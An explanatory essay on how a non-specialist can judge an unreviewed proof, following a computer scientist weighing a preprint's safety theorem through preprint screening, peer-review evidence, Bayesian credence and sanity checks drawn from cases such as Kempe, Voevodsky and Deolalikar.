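# How to judge an unreviewed technical claim that you cannot fully check yourself

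## What must be judged when a proof or result has not been reviewed?

Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science often first release a new result as a preprint, a paper they make public before other researchers, chosen by a journal or conference, have examined it. This peer review may come months later or never. Meanwhile, readers cite the preprint and build on it, and each has to decide how far to trust it.

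A computer scientist designing software to control a chemical plant might find a safety guarantee for learning agents claimed in the abstract of a 60-page preprint. Learning agents are programs that choose actions and adjust their behaviour according to the results. She has studied probability and algorithms, so she can follow the definitions, but the proof uses a branch of learning theory she has never worked in, and checking it line by line would take her months. She is a non-specialist reader, meaning someone with relevant technical training who could not verify the argument in reasonable time. She must say next week whether her design can rely on the theorem.

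### Truth, proof and meaning

To decide whether to trust the paper, a reader must judge whether the stated theorem is true, whether the written proof establishes it, and whether the theorem means what the author says it means.

A claim can be true even when the argument for it is wrong. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the right answer is 9/16. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021) describes a case from professional mathematics. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and a significant gap was found a few months later. He needed a year of intense work with a former student, Richard Taylor, to get round it, and produced a correct argument in 1995. In the meantime, a mathematician could reasonably have held that the proof was broken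 and the theorem probably true. Greiffenhagen, writing on how mathematicians check proofs, cites Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of 1879 that four colours suffice for any flat map, which was faulty even though the theorem is true.

De Toffoli calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof". Some simil-proofs are not proofs, and an outside reader can't tell which.

A theorem is true if its proof is sound, but it may still be true if the proof is flawed. A counterexample to the theorem therefore shows that the theorem is false and that the proof contains an error, even if nobody can find it. A gap in the proof shows only that the proof is incomplete as written.

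Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof correct. On the Standard View, a proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a derivation in a formal system, where every step follows an explicit rule. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, object that correctness in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, because some incorrect attempts have been exceptionally valuable and people may learn nothing from a correct derivation. The objection matters a good deal to a researcher who hopes to reuse the paper's ideas, but less to the computer scientist, who wants to rely on the result and so needs the proof, or some other proof, to be correct.

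The meaning of a result can be misstated even when the theorem is true and the proof is correct. Suppose a theorem states that the fraction of an agent's actions that are unsafe tends to zero the longer it runs, and the abstract summarises this as "the agent eventually becomes safe". An agent that acts unsafely at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, fits the theorem but not the summary. After 1,024 steps it has taken 11 unsafe actions, about 1 per cent of the total. After 1,048,576 steps it has taken 21, or about 0.002 per cent. The fraction tends to zero, but the unsafe actions never stop. That might be good enough for a film recommender, but not for a plant where a single wrong valve can cause an explosion. Checking the proof would not reveal this difference between the theorem and the abstract.

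### What a preprint server screens

The computer scientist found the paper on arXiv, a preprint server where volunteer experts screen every submission before it appears. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they "are not referees", and on a typical day they may screen ten papers in about ten minutes. They consider whether a paper is in the right subject area, has the form of scholarly work and is likely to interest professional researchers. They can turn away a paper that lacks substance or misrepresents its data, but they do not work through proofs. Other servers have similar practices. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, states in its *Moderation Policy* that it does no peer review and does not thoroughly evaluate papers.

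Other filters are based on who the author is or on crude signs of carelessness. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). arXiv does not expect the endorser to read the paper in detail or verify it. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, but only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A wrong inequality deep in a proof would not lead to suspension. arXiv's computer science section now posts surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, but it does not require this for research papers with new theorems.

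arXiv's light screening used to work better than it sounds. In *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, Singh (2025) interviewed Ginsparg, who described the filter as closer to "career review" than to peer review. An experienced moderator could often see at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature and methods. Language models have weakened that cue by producing fluent abstracts, plausible paragraphs and full reference lists. Missing steps show only when somebody tries to follow the logic.

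Moderators also have far more papers to screen. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026, up from 20,569 in the same month two years before. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). So the computer scientist can infer from a paper's presence on arXiv that it resembles research in its field, but she can infer very little about page 31. A post on a forum or a personal website may not have passed even that screen.

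### Relying on other people's work

Without a referee's verdict, a reader has two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence comes from the argument itself: its steps, assumptions, examples and consequences. If she works out a theorem's bound for an agent with only two possible actions and the bound fails, she has direct evidence against the paper. Indirect evidence concerns who made the claim, who has checked it and what they said. A learning theorist's remark that the central lemma looks right is indirect evidence.

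The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that experts could not do their work on direct evidence alone. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and since all 99 were experimentalists, none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for. Hardwig described this kind of dependence as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. On this account, someone is an expert partly because he so often relies on others within his own field, as a layman would.

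*Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) starts from the fact that even mathematicians often have to form a belief about a result without access to its proof. But they are selective about when to rely on a result they haven't checked themselves. The Diversity Reading List, summarising work by Andersen and colleagues, explains that waiting until several experts have checked the proof protects a mathematician's own work, and that of others, from errors.

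Hardwig thought that a rational layperson should not make up his own mind where expert opinion exists. He may raise objections, but the experts must judge whether those objections succeed. This advice is hard to apply to a new preprint, because Hardwig also insisted that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. When the paper is a week old, its author may be the only person known to have worked through the proof, so deferring to the experts amounts to taking the author's word.

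Hardwig also held that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), kept the point about mutual dependence but rejected this "no-evidence" thesis. Almassi's position is more useful to a reader who has to make a decision. If a careful checker approves sound proofs more often than broken ones, the checker's approval should raise her confidence.

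### What a neighbouring training adds

Hardwig's layman is also worse off than the computer scientist, who can understand most of the expert's reasons and assess some of them. The layman has not made the inquiry, could not make it, cannot assess the expert's reasons and may not even understand them. Hardwig gave his own position on relativity theory as an example, citing his losing struggle with first-year calculus.

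In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans named two levels of expertise between ignorance and mastery. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge of a field to hold an interesting conversation with its practitioners, and contributory expertise is enough to add to the field's results. Collins was their model of interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical talk. But as a reviewer in *American Scientist* noted, he could neither perform the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

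Interactional expertise comes from spending a long time in conversation with specialists. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argued that it can support technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, but that it decays without continued contact. They rank familiarity with a field's papers below interactional expertise, according to the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), because someone who only reads may not know which papers specialists take seriously. If the computer scientist spends a week reading the preprint and its references, she will still be at that lower level. She will not know that specialists regard a certain assumption as hopeless in practice, or that three earlier attempts failed on a certain kind of lemma.

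In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans went further and wrote that scientists have "nothing special to offer" on public technical decisions outside their own specialisms, which is too severe for mathematics. They were thinking of cases such as radioactive fallout on sheep farms, where much of the relevant knowledge lies in experience that no paper records. Mathematicians, however, are supposed to put the evidence on the page. De Toffoli's definition of a proof requires that people with the right training be able to grasp its content and supposed correctness from the presentation. Someone with half the right training can grasp part of it. She can check a special case, notice that a constant depends on something the abstract left out, or put a precise question to a specialist and understand the answer. She may also know more than the author about chemical plants, and judging what the result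 means will require that knowledge.

This sets her apart from Max, a character Grundmann invents in *Experts*. Max cannot prove anything, but he has a friend who is a famous mathematician and correctly answers every question he asks. Grundmann argues that Max is not an expert because he cannot reason from the evidence himself. Max also could not judge a preprint that his friend had not read.

### Putting a number on belief

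Different kinds of evidence need a common scale, such as credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The starting credence should reflect the base rate, which is how often similar claims turn out to be right.

Nobody has a good figure for how many mathematical papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen quotes a 1972 remark, made "somewhat in jest" by a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, and adds that this may exaggerate. Such flaws range from misprints to faults that destroy the proof. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) points out that if each step of a proof has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, a proof of more than seven hundred steps has more likely failed than not (0.999^700 is about 0.496). A 60-page proof can easily have that many steps. The calculation overstates the risk because it treats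 errors as independent and ignores the cross-checks authors use to catch their own mistakes, but it shows why a reader should start with less confidence in a long proof than in a short one.

Bayes' rule then gives the effect of each new piece of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

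The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Say the computer scientist starts with a credence of 0.6 that the proof is sound, which is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A colleague who works in learning theory spends an afternoon on the central lemma and reports no fault. The computer scientist guesses that the probability of this report is 0.9 if the proof is sound and 0.45 if it is broken, since the fault might lie elsewhere or escape notice. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.45 = 2, so her odds rise to 3 and her credence to 0.75. If the colleague had reported a fault, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and her credence would have dropped to about 0.21.

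The same rule applies to the paper's appearance on arXiv. If moderators accept 98 per cent of sound papers and 95 per cent of well-written papers with a buried error, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, and a credence of 0.6 that the paper is sound rises to 0.61. These inputs are also guesses. We need separate evidence to judge how often referees miss errors and which experts deserve a high ratio.

All these numbers concern the proof. Her credence in the theorem should be higher, because some broken proofs have true conclusions. If she thinks that half of them do, a credence of 0.75 in the proof gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88, for the theorem. If she then notices that the theorem bounds only the fraction of unsafe actions, she doesn't have to change either figure, but she would be foolish to rely on the theorem when building the plant.

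## How much does peer review add?

The computer scientist would probably trust the preprint more if a journal had accepted it. How much more depends on how often referees catch a fatal error in a proof, but researchers have rarely studied refereeing in mathematics. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen gives the fullest account, based on 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, and about 100 technical reports by referees. The editors spoke mostly about highly ranked journals, so his account may make refereeing across mathematics look better than it is.

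### What a mathematics referee does

Most mathematics journals ask only one person to check a paper's proofs. The prestigious ones first collect quick opinions on whether the result is important, often from senior mathematicians, and then ask a younger mathematician to check the proofs. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. At that rate, each page of the 60-page preprint would get eight to ten minutes. But one referee read 53 dense pages over several months, and another worked on nothing but one paper for six weeks.

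Referees usually look for the main structure of a proof, pick out the steps they would not know how to do themselves, and work through those. Faced with a 70-page paper on a famous problem, one interviewee would work out where the difficulty had to be, then open the paper at page 37. Referees seldom read line by line, and they give much less attention to steps that look routine. The referee of a 34-page paper read the first part carefully, thought it excellent and "simply believed the second part".

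Referees also read more closely when something makes them suspicious, such as a lemma that conflicts with what they know from other papers, a technique that seems too weak for the theorem, or writing that suddenly turns vague. They usually know the author's name too, and they check a recent PhD more strictly than an established mathematician, whom they check more strictly on work outside their usual field. One editor defended this as necessary because the system would break down if every paper got the same scrutiny.

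Favourable referee reports vary in how much the referee checked and how sure they are. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others write "The proof is correct I think", or admit that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. The American Mathematical Society asks only that a referee be "reasonably convinced". In an earlier survey of 13 editors, which Greiffenhagen cites, only about half expected referees to check all the details.

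Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they find a step they cannot follow, and the author usually manages to fill the gap. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed at this stage. The referee Nick Katz emailed Wiles a series of questions, which Wiles answered easily until he came to one he couldn't answer. Katz had earlier listened to Wiles lecture on the same proof without noticing the problem. Other gaps stay unresolved. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both thought was wrong, and they still had not found an error.

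### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical researchers have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how much reviewers miss. In a 1998 trial published in *JAMA*, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number.

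A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers during the trial had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

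These detection rates, between 25 and 33 per cent, do not apply directly to proofs. A medical reviewer cannot watch the trial, whereas a mathematics referee has the whole argument on the page and can repeat it, so errors in proofs should be easier to catch. But the errors left in a proof are ones its author missed, and they may be harder to spot than errors that researchers insert on purpose. A medical reviewer who finds only three of nine major errors still has enough reason to reject the paper, but a proof may contain only one fatal error, and a referee who misses it will pass the proof.

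More reviewers would help. If three reviewers each had a 30 per cent chance of spotting an error, and their chances were independent, at least one would spot it 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real gain is smaller, because reviewers tend to notice the same things, and an error that is hard for one is probably hard for the next. In all three of Schroter's papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments.

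### When two committees judge the same paper

The preprint is about learning agents, so its author might submit it to a machine-learning conference instead of a mathematics journal. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field, has twice tested whether its decisions are repeatable. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the program chairs of the 2014 conference, describes that year's test. The chairs split the reviewers at random into two separate committees and gave about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both.

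NeurIPS tested its peer review by having two committees judge the same papers. The second committee rejected 49.5 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). That figure is uncertain because the sample was small (116 by the 2023 paper's count, which is lower than the chairs' number). When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the rejection rate was 50.6 per cent. Committees deciding at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have rejected about 78 per cent of each other's choices, so the 2021 result was a 35 per cent improvement on chance. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

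None of this gives an error rate for theorems. Conference committees also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, and two committees can agree that a theorem is true but disagree about whether it matters. Greiffenhagen's editors considered correctness far more objective than importance. So if the computer scientist hears that NeurIPS rejected the preprint, she should not conclude much about the proof.

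### Errors in accepted mathematics

Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Kempe removed one region from the map, coloured the rest with four colours and then put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping the two colours along a connected chain of, say, red and green regions. This works for a region with four neighbours. For a region with five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap is valid alone, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on, which can leave two adjacent regions the same colour. A reader who checked the swaps separately would have found nothing wrong. Heawood could use Kempe's method to prove only that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer.

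Modern specialists have missed errors for just as long. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described two of his own in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. One was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he gave lectures while a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as he had stated it. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

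His other error took longer to settle. In 1989 he and Michael Kapranov had published a theorem about higher-dimensional algebraic structures. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint on arXiv arguing that their main result could not be true. Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, and Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it failed. The preprint was right, but Voevodsky went on believing in the published theorem until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers had enough doubts to avoid using the theorem, but nobody challenged its authors, who by then had strong reputations. Voevodsky concluded that a trusted author's technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Greiffenhagen's referees described much the same habit.

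The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has published several lists of his own mistakes, and they are more reassuring. *PostBQP Postscripts* (2014) lists four errors in papers about a decade old, none of which affected a paper's main message. Two years later, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* added five more. Three were faulty proofs, but other people recovered the main results or he could easily repair them. Another was a quantum money scheme that turned out to be insecure, though he had never claimed to prove it secure. The last was a false conclusion from a misread simulation, in a preprint that no referee had seen.

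One of the faulty proofs used a ratio of averages where it needed an average of ratios. Suppose X is always 1, and Y is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average of X/Y is 2/3, but the average of X divided by the average of Y is 1/2. The error remained in a 2010 paper until Lijie Chen, a visiting student, noticed it in 2016. Chen then found correct proofs of the two results that had depended on it.

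All the errors reported in Aaronson's *Yet more errors in papers* (2017) were in what he called "bonus" results, which he said authors and reviewers had checked much less carefully than the main ones. So a referee would probably have concentrated on the preprint's safety guarantee if it is the main theorem, but if it is a corollary on page 58, the computer scientist could infer less from a journal's acceptance.

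Peer review can also miss errors in main results. A 2015 paper by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis appeared at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, but one of its two main results depended on a wrong inequality. Aaronson recounted in *Yet more mistakes in papers* (2021) that three other researchers found the error, and that the five of them could at first rescue only the simplest case. He then learned that another team had already correctly proved the claim about quantum algorithms, though not the paper's more general statement.

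Aaronson estimated in 2016 that authors typically have to withdraw at most one of the 80 or so papers accepted at STOC or its sister conference FOCS. That is no more than about 1 per cent, but it counts only errors that somebody found and that ruined the whole paper. His own lists are also limited, because they come from one unusually candid author.

### What an unreviewed paper has missed

Greiffenhagen's interviewees knew that published papers contain mistakes, but almost all of them trusted published ones more than arXiv preprints. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Some journals will not accept a paper that relies on a result no journal has accepted.

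The simplest argument for review is that it gets a paper read. One editor said, admitting to some exaggeration, that thanks to review, papers are read at least once, by one person. Some mathematicians answer that people will read an important preprint anyway, and that an error in an unimportant one does no harm. This argument overlooks papers like the computer scientist's, which may matter a great deal to one engineer but hardly at all to other mathematicians. Without a journal referee, perhaps nobody but the author will ever work through the proof in such a paper.

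Review also makes authors explain themselves, which can expose an error that the reviewer has not identified. In 2021 Aaronson and his student Sabee Grewal retracted the main claim of a preprint about reconstructing certain quantum states from measurements. Readers and reviewers had sent confused comments that didn't quite locate the problem, and Aaronson and Grewal found it while trying to reply. An author who cannot fill a gap may withdraw the paper, and an editor may give up on a proof that is still unclear after three rounds of revision. If a journal later publishes the computer scientist's preprint, she should compare the two versions, because a heavily rewritten lemma may well be where a referee got stuck.

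Mathematicians don't treat publication as settling whether a proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prizes for solving famous problems only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Specialists continued to dispute a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, after a journal published it in 2021.

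Careful referees are also scarce. Greiffenhagen's editors were already complaining of too many papers and too few referees before the recent surge in arXiv submissions. Language models may also weaken the cues that referees rely on, as they have weakened the cues that moderators use. One interviewee treated a sudden drop in the level of detail as a reason to check every word, but a model can easily hide such a drop.

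The computer scientist can roughly estimate how much a referee's acceptance would raise her credence that the proof is sound. Suppose a referee would pass 90 per cent of sound proofs and catch a fatal error half the time. (She can ignore rejections for lack of interest if they are equally likely for sound and broken proofs.) The likelihood ratio for acceptance is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which would raise her credence from 0.6 to 0.73. If referees catch only 30 per cent of fatal errors, as the medical reviewers did with planted ones, acceptance would raise it to just 0.66. If they catch 80 per cent, it would rise to 0.87. The estimate of 0.73 is close to the 0.75 she reached after her colleague spent an afternoon on the central lemma, so one competent reader who reports honestly might give her most of the information a referee would have.

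## What can a reader test without following the whole proof?

Although the computer scientist cannot be that competent reader, she can work out what the theorem implies in a simple case, ask what else the same argument would prove, and compare the conclusion with the abstract. Each check takes hours rather than months.

### The simplest case

Suppose the preprint contains this short lemma about two controllers, programs that decide when to fill a tank and when to drain it.

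*Lemma.* If each controller, running alone, never lets the tank overflow, then a system that copies one or the other at every step never lets it overflow either.

*Proof.* Neither controller ever lets the tank overflow, so no action of either one causes an overflow. Every action of the combined system is an action of one of the two controllers. Therefore no action of the combined system causes an overflow.

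To test the lemma, she should choose the smallest numbers that leave something to check. With only one step, the system copies a single controller and the lemma is obviously true. So she tries two steps, with a tank that holds 2 litres and starts with 1. The first controller adds a litre and then drains one, so the level goes to 2 and back to 1. The second drains a litre and then adds one, so the level goes to 0 and back to 1. Neither controller overflows the tank, but if the system copies the first at step 1 and the second at step 2, it adds a litre both times, which brings the total to 3 litres and overflows the tank.

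The example shows her that the lemma is false and which step of the proof fails. The first controller's actions are safe at the levels that controller produces, but not at every level. Assuming that each controller is safe from any starting level would repair the lemma, but she would then have to ask whether the controllers in her plant meet that condition.

In *Proving A Proof Is A Proof* (2010), the theoretical computer scientist Richard Lipton advises authors to check all their lemmas in small cases. He recalls a claimed solution to a well-known problem that relied on a lemma about spaces of any dimension. The lemma failed even in one dimension. He also warns about proofs that dismiss a case by saying it works "in the same way" as another. A world expert once made a false claim like this because two cases were less symmetrical than they looked. A non-specialist can often write out the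 missing case by copying the other one and checking whether each step still holds.

A quick calculation can also support a surprising claim. In June 1978 Roger Apéry gave a talk on the number ζ(3), which is the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 and so on. He claimed to prove that it is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of two whole numbers. He relied on a strange new formula:

ζ(3) = 5/2 × (1/(1³ × 2) − 1/(2³ × 6) + 1/(3³ × 20) − …)

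When somebody asked Apéry where his formula came from, he replied, "They grow in my garden." According to a story Lipton heard from the mathematician Ron Graham, people started to leave. Then someone at the back checked the formula on a programmable calculator and found that it held to the calculator's precision, and the audience sat down again. Apéry was right. The first five terms of his formula already give 1.20207, and the true value is 1.20206 to five decimal places.

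The calculator check supported the formula but could not show that ζ(3) is irrational. Small cases can also mislead. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. When a theorem passes a simple test, a reader's credence should rise only a little. If she thinks that 80 per cent of broken proofs would also pass, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a credence of 0.6 rises to 0.65. If the theorem fails the test, and she has done the sums correctly, her credence should fall almost to zero.

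### Local and global errors

The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes local from global errors in one of the essays listed in *Links to Tao's blog articles* (2018). A local error is a faulty step that may be repaired while the rest of the proof stands, whereas a global error shows that no argument of this kind can work. A counterexample to the conclusion reveals a global error, because nobody can repair a proof of a false statement. A doubtful step may turn out to be a local error, or no error at all. Even referees often get stuck on steps that the author can explain, so getting stuck on page 31 shouldn't much reduce the computer scientist's confidence in the preprint.

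Both kinds of error have appeared in work on the graph isomorphism problem. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. There are 3,628,800 ways to relabel ten dots, so researchers want an algorithm that determines whether two graphs are isomorphic without trying every relabelling.

In November 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism that was far faster than any known before. After a year of scrutiny, the mathematician Harald Helfgott found an error confined to one part of the analysis, and Babai withdrew his claim about the speed. Babai repaired the error within days (Quanta Magazine, 2017), and Helfgott publicly confirmed that the repair worked (Nautilus, *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished Again*).

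Shmuel Friedland's error was more serious. In a January 2008 preprint called "Graph isomorphism is Polynomial", he claimed to have an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. He treated pairs of relabellings as the corners of a solid in many dimensions. For ten dots this solid has about 13 trillion corners, too many to list. Friedland described a second solid with fewer than 4,000 equations and claimed that the two were identical. If they had been, a standard method called linear programming could have found the answer quickly.

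The solids are identical for graphs with two dots but not for graphs with four. Joel Rosenberg found a counterexample, which Friedland (2008) acknowledged in a revised version of the preprint *On the graph isomorphism problem*. Cai, Lu and Xia (2008), in *A Family of Counter Examples to an Approach to Graph Isomorphism*, then showed how to build many more. Their method starts from a reordering of the dots. It produces no counterexamples for two or three dots, but it works for 16 of the 24 reorderings of four dots and 100 of the 120 reorderings of five, so a reader who stopped at three dots could easily have missed the problem.

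Before the error came out, several people had asked Scott Aaronson what he thought of the preprint. He had not read it, and he invited opinions on his blog from anyone who had. Three commenters said it looked good. The episode led him to ask how someone could decide in ten minutes whether such a paper was worth reading. *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* lists the warning signs he came up with, including several that a non-specialist can test.

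### Arguments that prove too much

Noga Alon and Babai pointed out that Friedland's approach would apply equally well to a harder problem, deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another. *Two graph isomorphism polytopes* (Onn, 2008) gives a short proof of the connection. The harder problem is NP-complete, so if Friedland had found another short list of equations to describe his first solid, his approach would have shown that P = NP.

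P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for all. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, so they would not expect any short list of equations to work. Friedland agreed that his approach was probably wrong.

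This objection was not a disproof, because nobody had proved that P ≠ NP. Lipton makes the same distinction when he tests his own ideas. If his method would also prove something known to be false, he abandons it. If it would settle another famous open problem, he continues much more carefully, and he almost always finds a hidden fault.

Aaronson's example of an argument that proves too much involves two puzzles, 3SAT and 2SAT. Each has a row of switches and a list of conditions, and the question is whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. In 3SAT, each condition gives positions for three switches, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on", and at least one of the three must be right. 2SAT is the same, except that each condition covers only two switches.

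With 100 switches, either puzzle has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 1 followed by 30 zeros. 2SAT is still easy to solve. If one switch in a demand is in the wrong position, the other must be in the right one, and that may force a third switch, and so on. A solver can turn switch 1 on and follow the chain of forced moves. If it leads to a contradiction, she tries switch 1 off. If that also fails, the puzzle has no solution. If either chain ends without a contradiction, she can keep those positions and start again with a switch she hasn't set. In 3SAT, which is NP-complete, a switch in the wrong position still leaves a choice between two others, so the chain branches.

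Many people have tried to prove that P ≠ NP by arguing that n switches have 2ⁿ settings, that an algorithm needs some time to rule out each one, and that 3SAT therefore takes exponential time. The same argument would show that 2SAT takes exponential time, which is false, so the argument is wrong. A reader can reject it this way without finding the mistake, which is the assumption that an algorithm must rule out the settings one by one.

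Lance Fortnow, who often receives such papers, listed this mistake first among three common types in *P v NP Papers Galore* (Computational Complexity, 2025). One reviewer who commented on Aaronson's list pointed out to an author that his proof also applied to 2SAT. The author replied that his lemma was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm, but he did not explain which step of his proof would fail.

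A related mistake has passed peer review. The journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article claiming to prove that SAT, the general form of these puzzles, requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. Fortnow linked to a reply by the article's authors without endorsing it.

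The computer scientist can apply the same test to her preprint by removing one of its assumptions. If the proof never uses the agent's learning rule, it would also apply to an agent that ignores its results and opens valves at random. That agent is clearly not safe, so either the proof is wrong or "safe" means something weaker than she thought.

### Deolalikar's proof

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a paper of about 100 pages claiming to prove that P ≠ NP. Unlike most such papers, it impressed experts. Lipton recalled in Communications of the ACM that Stephen Cook, who first posed the P versus NP problem, had called it "a serious effort". Aaronson was so confident the proof was wrong that he offered to pay Deolalikar $200,000 if it was correct. When people accused Aaronson of being nasty, Computational Complexity (2010) pointed out that he had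 also called the paper well written and competent on the history of the problem.

Deolalikar studied random puzzles like 3SAT, whose solutions can form a very complicated pattern. He argued that if a fast algorithm could solve them, the pattern would be simpler than it is. In tweets reproduced on the blog Healthy Algorithms, Ryan Williams was suspicious of this argument because some easy problems also have complicated solutions. One is XOR-SAT, in which each condition requires an odd or even number of certain switches to be on. The solutions of a random XOR-SAT puzzle can also form widely separated clusters, but school algebra finds a solution quickly by eliminating one unknown at a time. A complicated pattern of solutions therefore doesn't by itself show that a problem is hard.

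Neil Immerman found two flaws in a different part of the paper and described them in a letter, which Lipton (2010) published in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*. Deolalikar had used a theorem by Immerman and Moshe Vardi that describes polynomial-time computation in terms of logic. The theorem applies only when the objects under study come in a fixed order. Aaronson later attributed the proof's failure partly to confusion about whether its logic included such an order.

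Immerman's objection required expert knowledge of logic and concerned particular steps, which an author might hope to repair. Williams's objection applied to the whole argument, and a non-specialist could have raised it by asking why the argument doesn't also show that XOR-SAT is hard. Aaronson put this test first in a second list he wrote that month, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. He was fairly sure that it had refuted every attempted proof he had ever seen.

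Another check on the second list is whether a paper proves any weaker results along the way. P ≠ NP would imply many theorems that researchers have already proved about restricted kinds of algorithm, so a real proof should show roughly why those theorems are true. The computer scientist can look for something similar in her preprint. If the theorem covers agents with any number of possible actions, its two-action case should agree with textbook results, or at least not contradict them.

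### Impossibility results and the hard step

A reader can check whether a claimed result breaks a proven limit. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain problem. Once or twice afterwards, he could reject a paper without reading it because its result broke that limit. Sorting is a simpler example. Suppose a paper claims to sort any n items with 2n comparisons, each between two items. For nine items, that is 18 comparisons. Each has two possible answers, so together they can distinguish at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 orders. Nine items can be in 362,880 orders, so the claim must be wrong. But the reader should check that the limit applies, because an algorithm that reads the digits of numbers instead of comparing them in pairs isn't bound by it.

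Other results rule out some methods of proof. Suppose every algorithm can consult a black box that instantly answers certain hard questions. With some boxes P = NP and with others P ≠ NP, so an argument that works the same way with every box cannot settle whether P = NP.

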